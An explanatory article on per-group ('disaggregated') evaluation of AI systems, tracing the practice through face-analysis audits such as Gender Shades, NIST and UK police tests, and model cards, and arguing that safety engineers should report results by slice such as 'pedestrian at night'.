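# Per-group evaluation from algorithmic fairness as a model for reporting safety results by slice

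## What disaggregated evaluation measures and why safety engineers want something like it

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring an AI system's performance separately for each of several groups and reporting those results alongside or instead of a single average. It comes from research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated systems treat people unequally. Evaluators in that field usually group people by protected attributes, which are personal characteristics, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender, made the practice widely known. Model cards, short public documents about a model's intended use and measured performance, gave developers a place to publish such results.

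Testers more often reduce a system's scores on a set of test cases to one or two summary figures than report them by group. Burnell (2023) argues in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that such figures make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation, and names autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as uses where failures could be devastating. This concern is at least as much about safety as about fairness. An engineer deciding whether a car may drive itself after dark needs to know how well it detects people after dark, which an average over all hours does not show.

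### The definition and the arithmetic

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define a disaggregated evaluation as one in which evaluators assess and report a system's performance separately for different groups of people. They give no formula, but Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, do. Let D_a stand for the whole population of cases that belong to group a (all female patients over 80, say), and let m be a performance metric such as accuracy. The evaluator wants to estimate, for every group a, the value

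m(D_a)

Nobody can observe D_a in full, so the standard method is to estimate m(D_a) by computing m(S_a), where S_a is the subset of test cases from group a. The estimate gets noisier as S_a gets smaller, since its variance is typically inversely proportional to the number of cases.

The formula also works when a is not a group of people. Outside fairness research, the usual word for S_a is "slice", meaning a named subset of test data whose members share a stated property. That property can be "pedestrian at night" as well as "woman over 80".

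The overall error rate is the average of the group error rates, weighted by group size. If the test set holds n cases, of which n_a belong to group a, then

overall error rate = sum over all groups of (n_a / n) × (error rate of group a)

Barocas and colleagues give the example of a test set with 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every case in A right and every case in B wrong, yet its overall accuracy is a respectable 90%. That figure depends on the mix of test cases. The same system would score 99% with 99 cases from A and one from B, and 50% with 50 from each.

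The overall miss rate (the share of real cases that a system fails to detect, also called the false negative rate) weights each group by its share of the real cases, not of all cases. Some other metrics are not weighted averages of the group figures. For example, the area under the ROC curve measures how often a system gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It compares cases across groups as well as within them, so the overall figure can be above or below the figure for every group.

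Splitting the data by group does not help much if the evaluator picks the wrong metric. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a clinical system was 89% accurate for men with a high body mass index but detected only about 10% of those who had the condition. Both figures are possible because few of the men had it (the published rates imply roughly 7%), so a system that nearly always answers "no" is right about most of them. This may be the more worrying example for a safety engineer, because the evaluator did break the results down by group and could still have been reassured by the accuracy figure.

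### Older practice in drug trials and face recognition

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been encouraging drug companies to analyse their trial data by subgroup since the 1980s, but in about half of cases the companies did not do so consistently. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998), a final rule, therefore explicitly required applications to present effectiveness and safety data by sex, age and race. When appropriate, applications must also present these data for other groups, such as patients with kidney failure, who may respond differently to a drug for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

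The rule covers only data that companies have already collected, so it does not require them to recruit more patients. The FDA conceded that many trials include too few patients from particular subgroups for a statistically rigorous comparison. One critic of the proposal complained that it accepted a real risk of false positives to avoid a largely theoretical risk of false negatives. The FDA can still refuse to file an application that lacks a proper analysis by sex, according to *Women and Minorities Guidance Requirements* (2025), a summary from HHS, the FDA's parent department.

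Face recognition researchers were also reporting results by slice well before Gender Shades, mostly starting with physical conditions. In *Quo vadis Face Recognition?* (2001), Gross, Shi and Cohn tested FaceIt, a leading commercial system, on photographs of 68 people taken from thirteen camera positions. With a frontal photograph of each person for reference, FaceIt recognised 93% of faces when the camera was about 16 degrees to one side, 62% to 75% at about 31 degrees, and at most 13% at 44 degrees or more. On a different set of photographs, it recognised 81% of faces when a scarf covered the lower face and 10% when the person wore sunglasses.

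Government testers worked the same way. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) reports on systems from ten companies. When set to accept 1% of impostors, the best of them accepted 95% of genuine users from indoor photographs and 54% from photographs taken outdoors on the same day. Earlier tests in the series had broken results down by pose, lighting and the time between photographs, and the 2002 test was the first to add sex and age.

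The demographic breakdown that made the method famous extended something engineers already did. Someone who asks for results on pedestrians at night wants something closer to FaceIt's results by camera angle than to Gender Shades.

### Why, who, when, what, where and how

Barocas and colleagues focus mostly on the decisions an evaluator makes before and after splitting the data. They sort these decisions roughly under six question words.

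The "why" of an evaluation is its goal. An evaluator may want to show a disparity, measured as a difference or ratio between two groups' performance, or to find its cause. The evaluator may be concerned with what happened to particular people in the past, such as defendants a risk-scoring system had already scored, or with what could happen to anyone who encounters the system. The "who" covers both the people who run the test and the groups they compare. Outsiders tend to have more credibility, but they can usually only give a system inputs and observe its outputs, while developers know the parts and how they fit together. The "why" and "who" both affect the "when". Outsiders mostly test products already on the market, whereas developers can test before release, when a bad result can still prevent it.

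"What" is the choice between testing a whole system and testing one component. A system cannot identify a face until another component has detected one, so testing identification only on pictures where detection succeeded leaves out the people the detector missed. Testing how well a car brakes only for pedestrians its cameras have already detected makes the same mistake. "Where" is the choice between testing in the laboratory and testing in actual use. A test on sharp frontal portraits does not measure how a shop's wall-mounted camera performs, and a laboratory test leaves out any human operator who acts on the system's output.

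"How" covers nearly everything else, including the metric, the source of the test data, the statistical analysis, and how much to publish. Evaluators also have to choose whether to report a disparity as a difference or a ratio. If a system's miss rate is 0.01 for one group and 0.1 for another, the difference is 0.09, which sounds small, but the second rate is ten times the first.

The hardest part of deciding how to evaluate is dealing with factors other than the group itself. An evaluator can use data that mirror real use and hope that nothing else differs between the groups. Holding the other factors constant, for instance by testing only in good light, gives a cleaner comparison. But poor light hurts face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light alone would miss that disparity. Varying the other factors over a range and reporting each combination is the most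 conclusive approach, but also the most laborious.

### Exploratory and confirmatory evaluations

How carefully an evaluation must be designed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which aim for conclusive evidence about disparities, from exploratory ones, which do not. Like a scientific experiment, a confirmatory evaluation states its hypotheses clearly and accounts for every factor that can affect performance, which is feasible mainly when there are few groups and few other factors. An exploratory evaluation can be much looser, and its findings can become hypotheses for a confirmatory one. Because confirmatory evaluations are so difficult to design, Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

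The face recognition record supports this concession about the field's best-known results. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found a higher miss rate for photographs of Asian people than for photographs of Black or white people. It noted in its report that the cause might be that the time between the two photographs of each person differed between the groups. That explanation is plausible, because Phillips and colleagues had found in the 2002 test that the top systems lost about five percentage points for each year between photographs.

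Sex is an even better example, because two evaluations reached opposite results. Gross and colleagues found that FaceIt recognised 91.66% of women and 83.4% of men, averaged over all conditions except sunglasses. They had data on about 130 people and called the database too small for general conclusions. Phillips and colleagues used data on 37,437 people from an archive of Mexican visa applications and found that the top systems identified men more often than women, by six to nine points. To check that the result didn't depend on one sample, they repeated the comparison on twelve separate sets of 3,000 people. Every system identified men more often in every set, and a comparison that balanced the numbers by sex and age had the same result.

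This comes much closer to confirmation but still falls short of the standard that Barocas and colleagues set. Nobody controlled which faces the companies had used to train their systems, and the testers could not explain the gap. Even with unlimited data, a disparity can be real without being a defect in the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that a model that does as well as possible for every group generally will not do equally well for all of them, because the data differ from group to group.

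The distinction matters when such results are used as evidence of safety. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which grades test results by how strongly they support the verification of an AI system, rates analysis by subgroup across several datasets as high-level evidence and an isolated metric as low-level. That ranking seems right, but whether subgroup analysis deserves the top grade must depend on the datasets, since several with the same flaw would agree with each other.

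### The safety engineer's vocabulary

Safety engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operating domain. For example, a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians might be designed for city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day and by night, but not for snow.

A hazard is a condition or system behaviour that can lead to harm, such as a car continuing towards a person its cameras have failed to detect. Fairness researchers sometimes use the word more widely. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), for example, includes cases where certain groups systematically receive fewer benefits from a system. Severity is how bad the resulting harm would be. A pedestrian the detector misses may well die if the car is travelling at 50 km/h, but will probably only be bruised if it is moving at walking pace in a car park, even though the detector's error is the same.

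Exposure is how often the system meets a condition in use, not how often the condition appears in the test data. An invented example shows why engineers insist on the difference. Suppose the test set has 9,500 pedestrians in daylight and 500 at night, and the detector misses 1% of those in daylight and 20% of those at night. It then misses 195 of the 10,000 pedestrians, or just under 2%. Now suppose that 30% of the pedestrians the car meets on the road are out at night. The miss rate in use is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.7%, more than three times the test figure. This is the same weighted average as in the 90/10 example, but with weights from the road instead of the test set.

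The manufacturer would normally present all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In this example the stated use includes driving at night. An overall miss rate of 2% cannot support the part of the argument about night driving. A result for the slice "pedestrian at night" is at least relevant to that part, even though here it would make the safety case fail.

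Safety engineers therefore have good reason to want something like disaggregated evaluation. The formula carries over from fairness because a can be any slice. Looking for disparities between groups of people is less certain to carry over, since the concern is injury instead of unequal treatment. If the car's detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night whatever their skin tone, sex or age, an evaluator who compares those groups will find no disparity, even though pedestrians in every group are in danger.

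## How audits of face analysis established per-group testing

Government testers had been breaking down face recognition results by sex and age since 2002, but companies that sold face analysis software had little reason to do the same. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers, which label a photograph of a face "male" or "female". The products' documentation gave no accuracy figures on any existing gender benchmark, by group or overall. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit.

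### Why the existing test sets would not do

An evaluator can report results by group only if the test set contains enough people from each group. LFW, a collection of celebrity photographs that had long been the standard test of face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One research team had reported 97.35% accuracy on it without giving separate figures by race or gender. LFW also excluded any face that face detection software missed, because its compilers had used such software to find the photographs.

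Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two newer sets by skin type. IJB-A, a US government set from 2015, contained 500 public figures. Its compilers had sought people from many regions and had not used a face detector, yet 79.6% of the people had lighter skin. In Adience, a 2014 set for testing gender classifiers, 86.2% of the 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label had lighter skin.

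Only 22 of the people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a single mistake would move their error rate by more than four percentage points. The caption of the paper's bar chart gives the 4.4% figure for Adience, but the text gives it for IJB-A, and the totals agree with the text. Adding the 16.0% who were darker-skinned men gives 20.4%, which is the share of darker-skinned people in IJB-A, while the share in Adience is 13.8%.

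Earlier research on ethnicity and gender classification had similar gaps. One study found no effect of ethnicity, but it sorted everyone into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

### Choosing and labelling 1,270 parliamentarians

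Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures with known names, and government websites publish their photographs under permissive licences. To get enough women, Buolamwini and Gebru started from an international ranking of parliaments by gender parity. Rwanda ranked first, and Senegal and South Africa were the next African countries on the list. Iceland, Finland and Sweden also ranked near the top, and most of their parliamentarians have light skin.

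The six parliaments supplied 1,270 people: 437 from South Africa, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda and 63 from Iceland. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the total, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because people of one race can have very different skin, and racial categories change between countries and over time. Skin type also has a plausible connection to the errors, because default camera settings favour lighter skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. Three annotators labelled every portrait, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", partly because a label from a photograph could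 easily be one type off. This hides any differences within each group, but they had chosen countries with skin types near opposite ends of the scale, which left fewer borderline cases.

The annotators labeled gender based on names, titles and appearance. They used only two categories because the products did. The companies did not explain whether their software was meant to identify sex or gender identity.

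The portraits were an easy test because most people faced the camera in steady light with a neutral or smiling expression. Buolamwini and Gebru chose such photographs deliberately and expected higher error rates on more varied ones.

### Error rates for the four groups

They ran the test in April and May 2017 on products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Microsoft and IBM had large shares of the market. Including Face++ let them check earlier findings that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each did better on their own populations.

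| Classifier | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The percentages make sense as the share of faces in each group that the classifier got wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru call them one minus the positive predictive value, but positive predictive value usually means the share of positive answers that are correct. That measure would be useless for a group containing only women, since every answer of "female" would be correct.

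All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The IBM and Face++ products misclassified about a third of them, where random guessing would misclassify half. Reporting results by gender or skin tone alone would have understated this problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Darker skin was not always a disadvantage, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

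### How the mix of faces changes the average

Weighted by group size, Microsoft's four error rates average out to its overall figure:

0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% = 6.3%

Darker-skinned women account for 4.4 of those 6.3 points. The classifier got about 80 faces wrong, and about 56 of them belonged to darker-skinned women.

Now suppose the same classifier, with the same four error rates, faced a test set with IJB-A's mix of people:

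0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% = 2.2%

The overall error rate falls by almost two thirds even though the software is the same. IBM's would fall from 12.1% to about 5.1%. The change in the mix of groups is enough to make a classifier that misclassifies one in five darker-skinned women look 98% accurate overall. These calculations isolate the effect of the mix. Both products would probably make more errors on IJB-A itself, because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting.

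Recalculating the overall error rate from the group rates is also an easy way to check a published table. IBM's group rates reproduce its 12.1%, but those for Face++ give 9.2% instead of the published 10.0%. The mistake is most likely in the 6.0% for lighter-skinned women, because the published Face++ totals for women, for lighter-skinned people and for everyone each imply a rate between 9% and 10% for that group. The main finding about darker-skinned women does not depend on that figure.

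### What the South African photographs rule out

The African and European portraits differed in more than skin tone. The European ones tended to have higher resolution, while those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Poor photographs, rather than skin tone, might therefore explain the classifiers' errors on darker-skinned people.

South Africa's parliament offered a way to test whether differences between the countries' photographs explained the disparities. Its 437 members included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, and their photographs had the most consistent pose and lighting and a resolution comparable to the European ones. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1%, while no product's error rate for any other group exceeded 5.7%. Buolamwini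 and Gebru concluded that the differences in photographs could not fully account for the disparities.

That conclusion holds up well for darker-skinned women, but the results for darker-skinned men are more complicated. Microsoft misclassified about 19 of the 318 darker-skinned men in the full set, and none of those 19 was South African. Its error rate for the 126 darker-skinned men from other countries, mostly Senegal and Rwanda, was about 15%. The same calculation for IBM gives an error rate of about 22% outside South Africa, compared with 5.7% within it. Photograph quality, or something else that varies by country, probably did affect the error rates for these men.

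The South African comparison also leaves other explanations open. Using identical camera settings for every sitter can still underexpose darker faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru go too far when they suggest that the quality of sensor readings did not confound their results. They acknowledge that skin tone itself may not be the cause. Darker skin may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. The subset also had only 27 lighter-skinned women and 64 lighter-skinned men, so the error rates of zero for some of these groups are very uncertain.

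This uncertainty about causes doesn't prevent anyone from reporting that the classifiers failed on darker-skinned women, but an engineer who wanted to fix the classifiers would need to know more.

### The repeat test and why the audit worked

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the three products again on the same portraits in August 2018. IBM had released a new version in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. The gap in error rate between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Error fell most for darker-skinned women with every product, although they still had the highest error rate. The companies had narrowed the gaps while also reducing overall error.

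Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. These results suggest that the audit caused the improvements at the companies it covered, but they don't establish it, because nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their updates, which is more direct evidence of the audit's effect.

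Several features of the audit probably contributed. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies, whereas other auditors had often kept vendors anonymous or examined only one. Because three competitors appeared in the same table, a company that did nothing risked looking worse than the other two. The audit used few enough groups that a journalist or customer could understand the results quickly. The companies also had time to respond, since they received the findings in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. Security researchers similarly warn a software company before publishing a vulnerability. The repeat test then allowed outsiders to check the claimed improvements.

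IBM reported that its updated software had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on the company's own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which the software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Both calculations may have been correct, but only the auditors' figure measures the error rate customers would see if the software classified every face it detects. That figure still excludes people whose faces the software failed to detect.

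A small, public test also has drawbacks. The portraits had not been released when the companies updated their products, but the paper described the set well enough for anyone to rebuild it, so the new versions might have improved more on parliamentarians than on other people. Companies may also concentrate on the few groups in the table. Collecting more varied training data can harm the people it is meant to help. For example, IBM built a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to take part in face recognition research.

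### From gender classification to face recognition

The New York Times reported the *Gender Shades* results under a headline about facial recognition, which is a different task from sorting faces into categories. A recognition system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can make a false positive error by matching photographs of two different people, or a false negative error by failing to match two photographs of the same person.

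Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people were citing studies of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition. They tested face recognition directly for NIST, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots and pictures from immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the rest they used country of birth instead and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

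False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With the application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China instead produced few false positives for East Asians. Women had more false positives than men, but the difference was smaller than that between races.

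The false negatives also support the suspicion about photograph quality. In mugshots, which police take with a standardised setup, Black and white people had the lowest false negative rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The same group can therefore have a low or high error rate depending on how the photographs were taken.

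Grother and colleagues also objected to how academic researchers usually compared groups. Many adjusted the threshold separately for each group until the false positive rate reached a chosen value, and then compared false negatives. In practice nearly every system applies one threshold to everybody, so separate adjustment hides differences in false positives. Grother and colleagues recommended reporting both error rates for each group at the threshold the system will use. The same advice applies to a pedestrian detector, which will not have a separate threshold for each kind of pedestrian.

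Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and NIST (2019) stressed in its announcement that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Because disparities varied by algorithm, Grother and colleagues advised anyone running a system to test their own algorithm on their own photographs.

NIST has kept testing since then. Its *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, of how both error rates vary by age, sex and race for algorithms that compare two photographs. NIST also tests software that estimates age, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic disparities are shrinking among the newest of these algorithms.

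### Tests of police systems in the United Kingdom

British police use face recognition to search custody photographs in the Police National Database and identify people in images from investigations. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 retrospective face recognition searches across England and Wales in 2024. In December 2025 the government published a test of the database's algorithm, which comes from the company Cognitec.

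The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test in which the laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 images. Most of the images were police custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. When the volunteer was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so on that measure the system was almost perfect for every group.

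The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database, in which any match is false. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Share of searches | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct person found, if in the database | 99.8% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| False match, everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| False match, Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
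| False match, Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| False match, Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| False match, Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| False match, White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| False match, White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall false match rate is 2.7%, but the rate for Black women is almost 10%. Only 60 Black women took part, so that estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, which is still far above the rate for White people. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false matches, but the groups then differ in how often the system misses people who are in the database. It finds 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people.

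The laboratory also did a calculation much like the one with IJB-A. At a threshold of 0.7, a search for someone not in the database had a 34% chance of producing a false match when the six groups made up equal shares of the searches. Reweighting the searches to match each group's share of police arrests reduced this to 13%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does.

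That conclusion could be falsely reassuring. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests in these figures but 9% of the people whom the system would wrongly put first. The test database had equal numbers from each group, which the real one presumably does not, so the true share may be quite different from 9%. With the arrest mix, false matches put a Black woman first less often, mainly because fewer of the searches are for Black women. The algorithm is no better, and a search for a Black woman who is not in the database still has a 71.6% chance of producing a false match at this threshold.

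The tested software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for its worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between its 2018 and 2024 versions. A per-group result applies only to the version tested, and users who do not update do not get later improvements.

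Testing had not ensured that those responsible for oversight knew about the bias. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office responded to the criticism by saying it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias.

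The new algorithm is presumably the one from Idemia that the Home Office plans to use in a national face matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers and photographs. The result was clearly better than Cognitec's. Every score for two photographs of the same person was higher than every score for photographs of different people, so the algorithm made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds.

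It is weaker evidence about police work, because the volunteers' photographs were generally sharp and well posed. The laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores and that users may need a different threshold. Disparities appeared at thresholds outside the error-free range. Testing at several thresholds therefore seems wise. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a later test that considered equitability at three thresholds.

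The phrase "no statistically significant" also needs care, because even a large difference can look like chance in a small sample. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if there is no variation between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it has no real consequences for the people concerned. The second condition is therefore easier to meet with fewer volunteers. At one threshold below the error-free range, Idemia's algorithm produced false matches in 9.1% of searches for Black women and 3.2% of those for White women, but the laboratory did not find the variation across the six groups significant.

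## How model cards and laws turned per-group results into a reporting duty

An audit like *Gender Shades* happens only if an outsider decides to run one. In the same year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish per-group results themselves, in a one- to two-page document accompanying every model they release. New York City and the European Union have since passed laws requiring some form of per-group reporting, but counts of what developers and employers publish suggest that the practice is still not standard.

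The original argument for model cards drew on practices in older industries and rested partly on physical safety. Electronics manufacturers publish datasheets that show how a component performs under different test conditions. Engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

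### The nine parts of a model card

A model card opens with details such as the model's developer, date, version and licence. Under "intended use", the developer states what the model is for, who should use it and which uses to avoid. This roughly describes what a safety engineer would call the operating domain.

Two parts of a model card describe the evaluation data and the training data. For the evaluation data, the developer names the test sets and explains why they are suitable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model for a particular workplace might need one test set that resembles the people there and another with people on whom it may perform worse, such as children and the elderly. If the training data is confidential, the developer should at least give the mix of groups in it. The last two parts, ethical considerations and caveats, cover remaining risks and any groups missing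 from the tests.

The per-group results depend on the other three parts, which are factors, metrics and quantitative analyses. Factors are anything that may change how well the model performs, including groups of people, instruments such as a camera lens, and environments. Face detectors, for example, often do worse in low light or humid air. A developer could therefore report results for "pedestrian at night" without changing the form.

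The form has two prompts about factors. "Relevant factors" are those that could foreseeably affect performance, and "evaluation factors" are those for which the card reports results. If the two lists differ, the developer should explain why. This may be the most useful prompt on the form for a safety engineer, because without it a reader cannot tell whether the developer had no way to test a factor such as rain or never thought of it.

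Under "metrics", the developer explains which measures and decision thresholds the card uses and how uncertain the figures are. For a classifier, Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing four error rates:

- the false positive rate, which is the share of real negatives that the model labels positive
- the false negative rate, or miss rate
- the false discovery rate, which is the share of the model's positive answers that are wrong
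- the false omission rate, which is the share of its negative answers that are wrong.

Different people care about different errors. Someone running a surveillance system may want few misses, while the people it watches may want few false alarms. The developer should therefore say which error rates took priority and why. Ideally, a digital model card would have a slider that shows the results at other thresholds. This would have been useful for the British police algorithm, whose errors fell on different groups at different thresholds.

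A model card's quantitative analyses section reports the results, with confidence intervals where possible. Unitary results cover one factor at a time, and intersectional results cover combinations. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for both with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors over discrimination against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were all White women, and the Black factory workers were all men. Hiring figures by sex and by race would each have looked acceptable, even though the company had hired no Black women for those jobs.

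### A card for a smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They intended the model for uses such as finding cheerful pictures or describing photographs to blind people, and warned against using it to detect emotions. They tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

The card lists eight relevant factors: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. It reports results for only gender and age, because no public set of smiling faces had labels for the other six. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", which introduced the format, recognizes that the problem is circular. A test set with skin type labels might not exist until reporting by skin type becomes standard, but reporting by skin type is hard without such a test set.

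The results are the four error rates for each gender, age group and combination of the two. The model missed more smiles among men than among women. Its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so it was more often wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that further training with pictures of older men may help.

That could be right, but the false discovery rate also depends on how often people in a group smile. Suppose a model labels 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling and misses 10% of smiling ones in every group. If half the people in a group are smiling, 10% of the model's "smiling" labels are wrong. If only 30% are smiling, 21% are wrong, even though the model's error rates on smiling and unsmiling faces haven't changed. Readers can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the group's false positive rate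 is also high, which is a good reason to publish all four rates.

The other example card compares two versions of a program that scores comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the developers later reduced the problem. A card therefore needs updating with each release.

### Datasheets and the origin of the labels

Per-group error rates are reliable only if the labels that put people in groups are accurate. Datasheets for datasets, proposed by Gebru and others, document the data instead of the model. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to work alongside datasheets, and they wanted the data documentation to include who labelled the examples, what instructions and pay the annotators received, and how often the annotators agreed with each other.

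The people who labelled CelebA judged each celebrity's age and gender from appearance, so "older men" in the smile detector's results means men who looked old to an annotator. A safety report has the same problem with conditions. If one annotator labels dusk as night and another labels it as day, the miss rate for "pedestrian at night" will partly reflect who labelled the pictures.

### What developers publish voluntarily

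In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card, or about 43% (the paper prints 44.2%). Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so the card itself was already close to standard by usage.

Liang and colleagues found that about 74% of model cards had a section on training, but only 15.4% had one on evaluation. Evaluation sections were more common for popular models, appearing in the cards of 47 of the 100 most downloaded. Across all cards, 26.9% of evaluation sections contained results, so about 4% of cards reported any. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set.

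Liang and colleagues did not count cards with per-group results, but these figures imply that very few had any in their evaluation section. The real share could be somewhat higher, because the researchers identified sections by keywords and topics by sentence, so they could have missed results in a table or elsewhere on the card. The count is also old, and the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so most of the cards there now were not included. At the time, though, the share of cards with an evaluation section was falling.

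One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average, and downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models. By contrast, Buolamwini and Gebru had to build and label a new test set before they could calculate any error rate by skin type. Writing a card takes little time and may attract users, but most of the work behind a per-group result is labelling data and running tests, which the card format doesn't help developers do.

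### European and American rules that do not yet bind

The EU's AI Act makes some per-group reporting mandatory for high-risk systems. Under Article 13, a system's instructions must describe, "when appropriate", its "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the developer intends it to be used. Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which regulators can inspect, to include "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". The words "when appropriate" in Article 13 allow a developer to argue that a breakdown is unnecessary.

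These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It is therefore too early to judge how developers will interpret "when appropriate".

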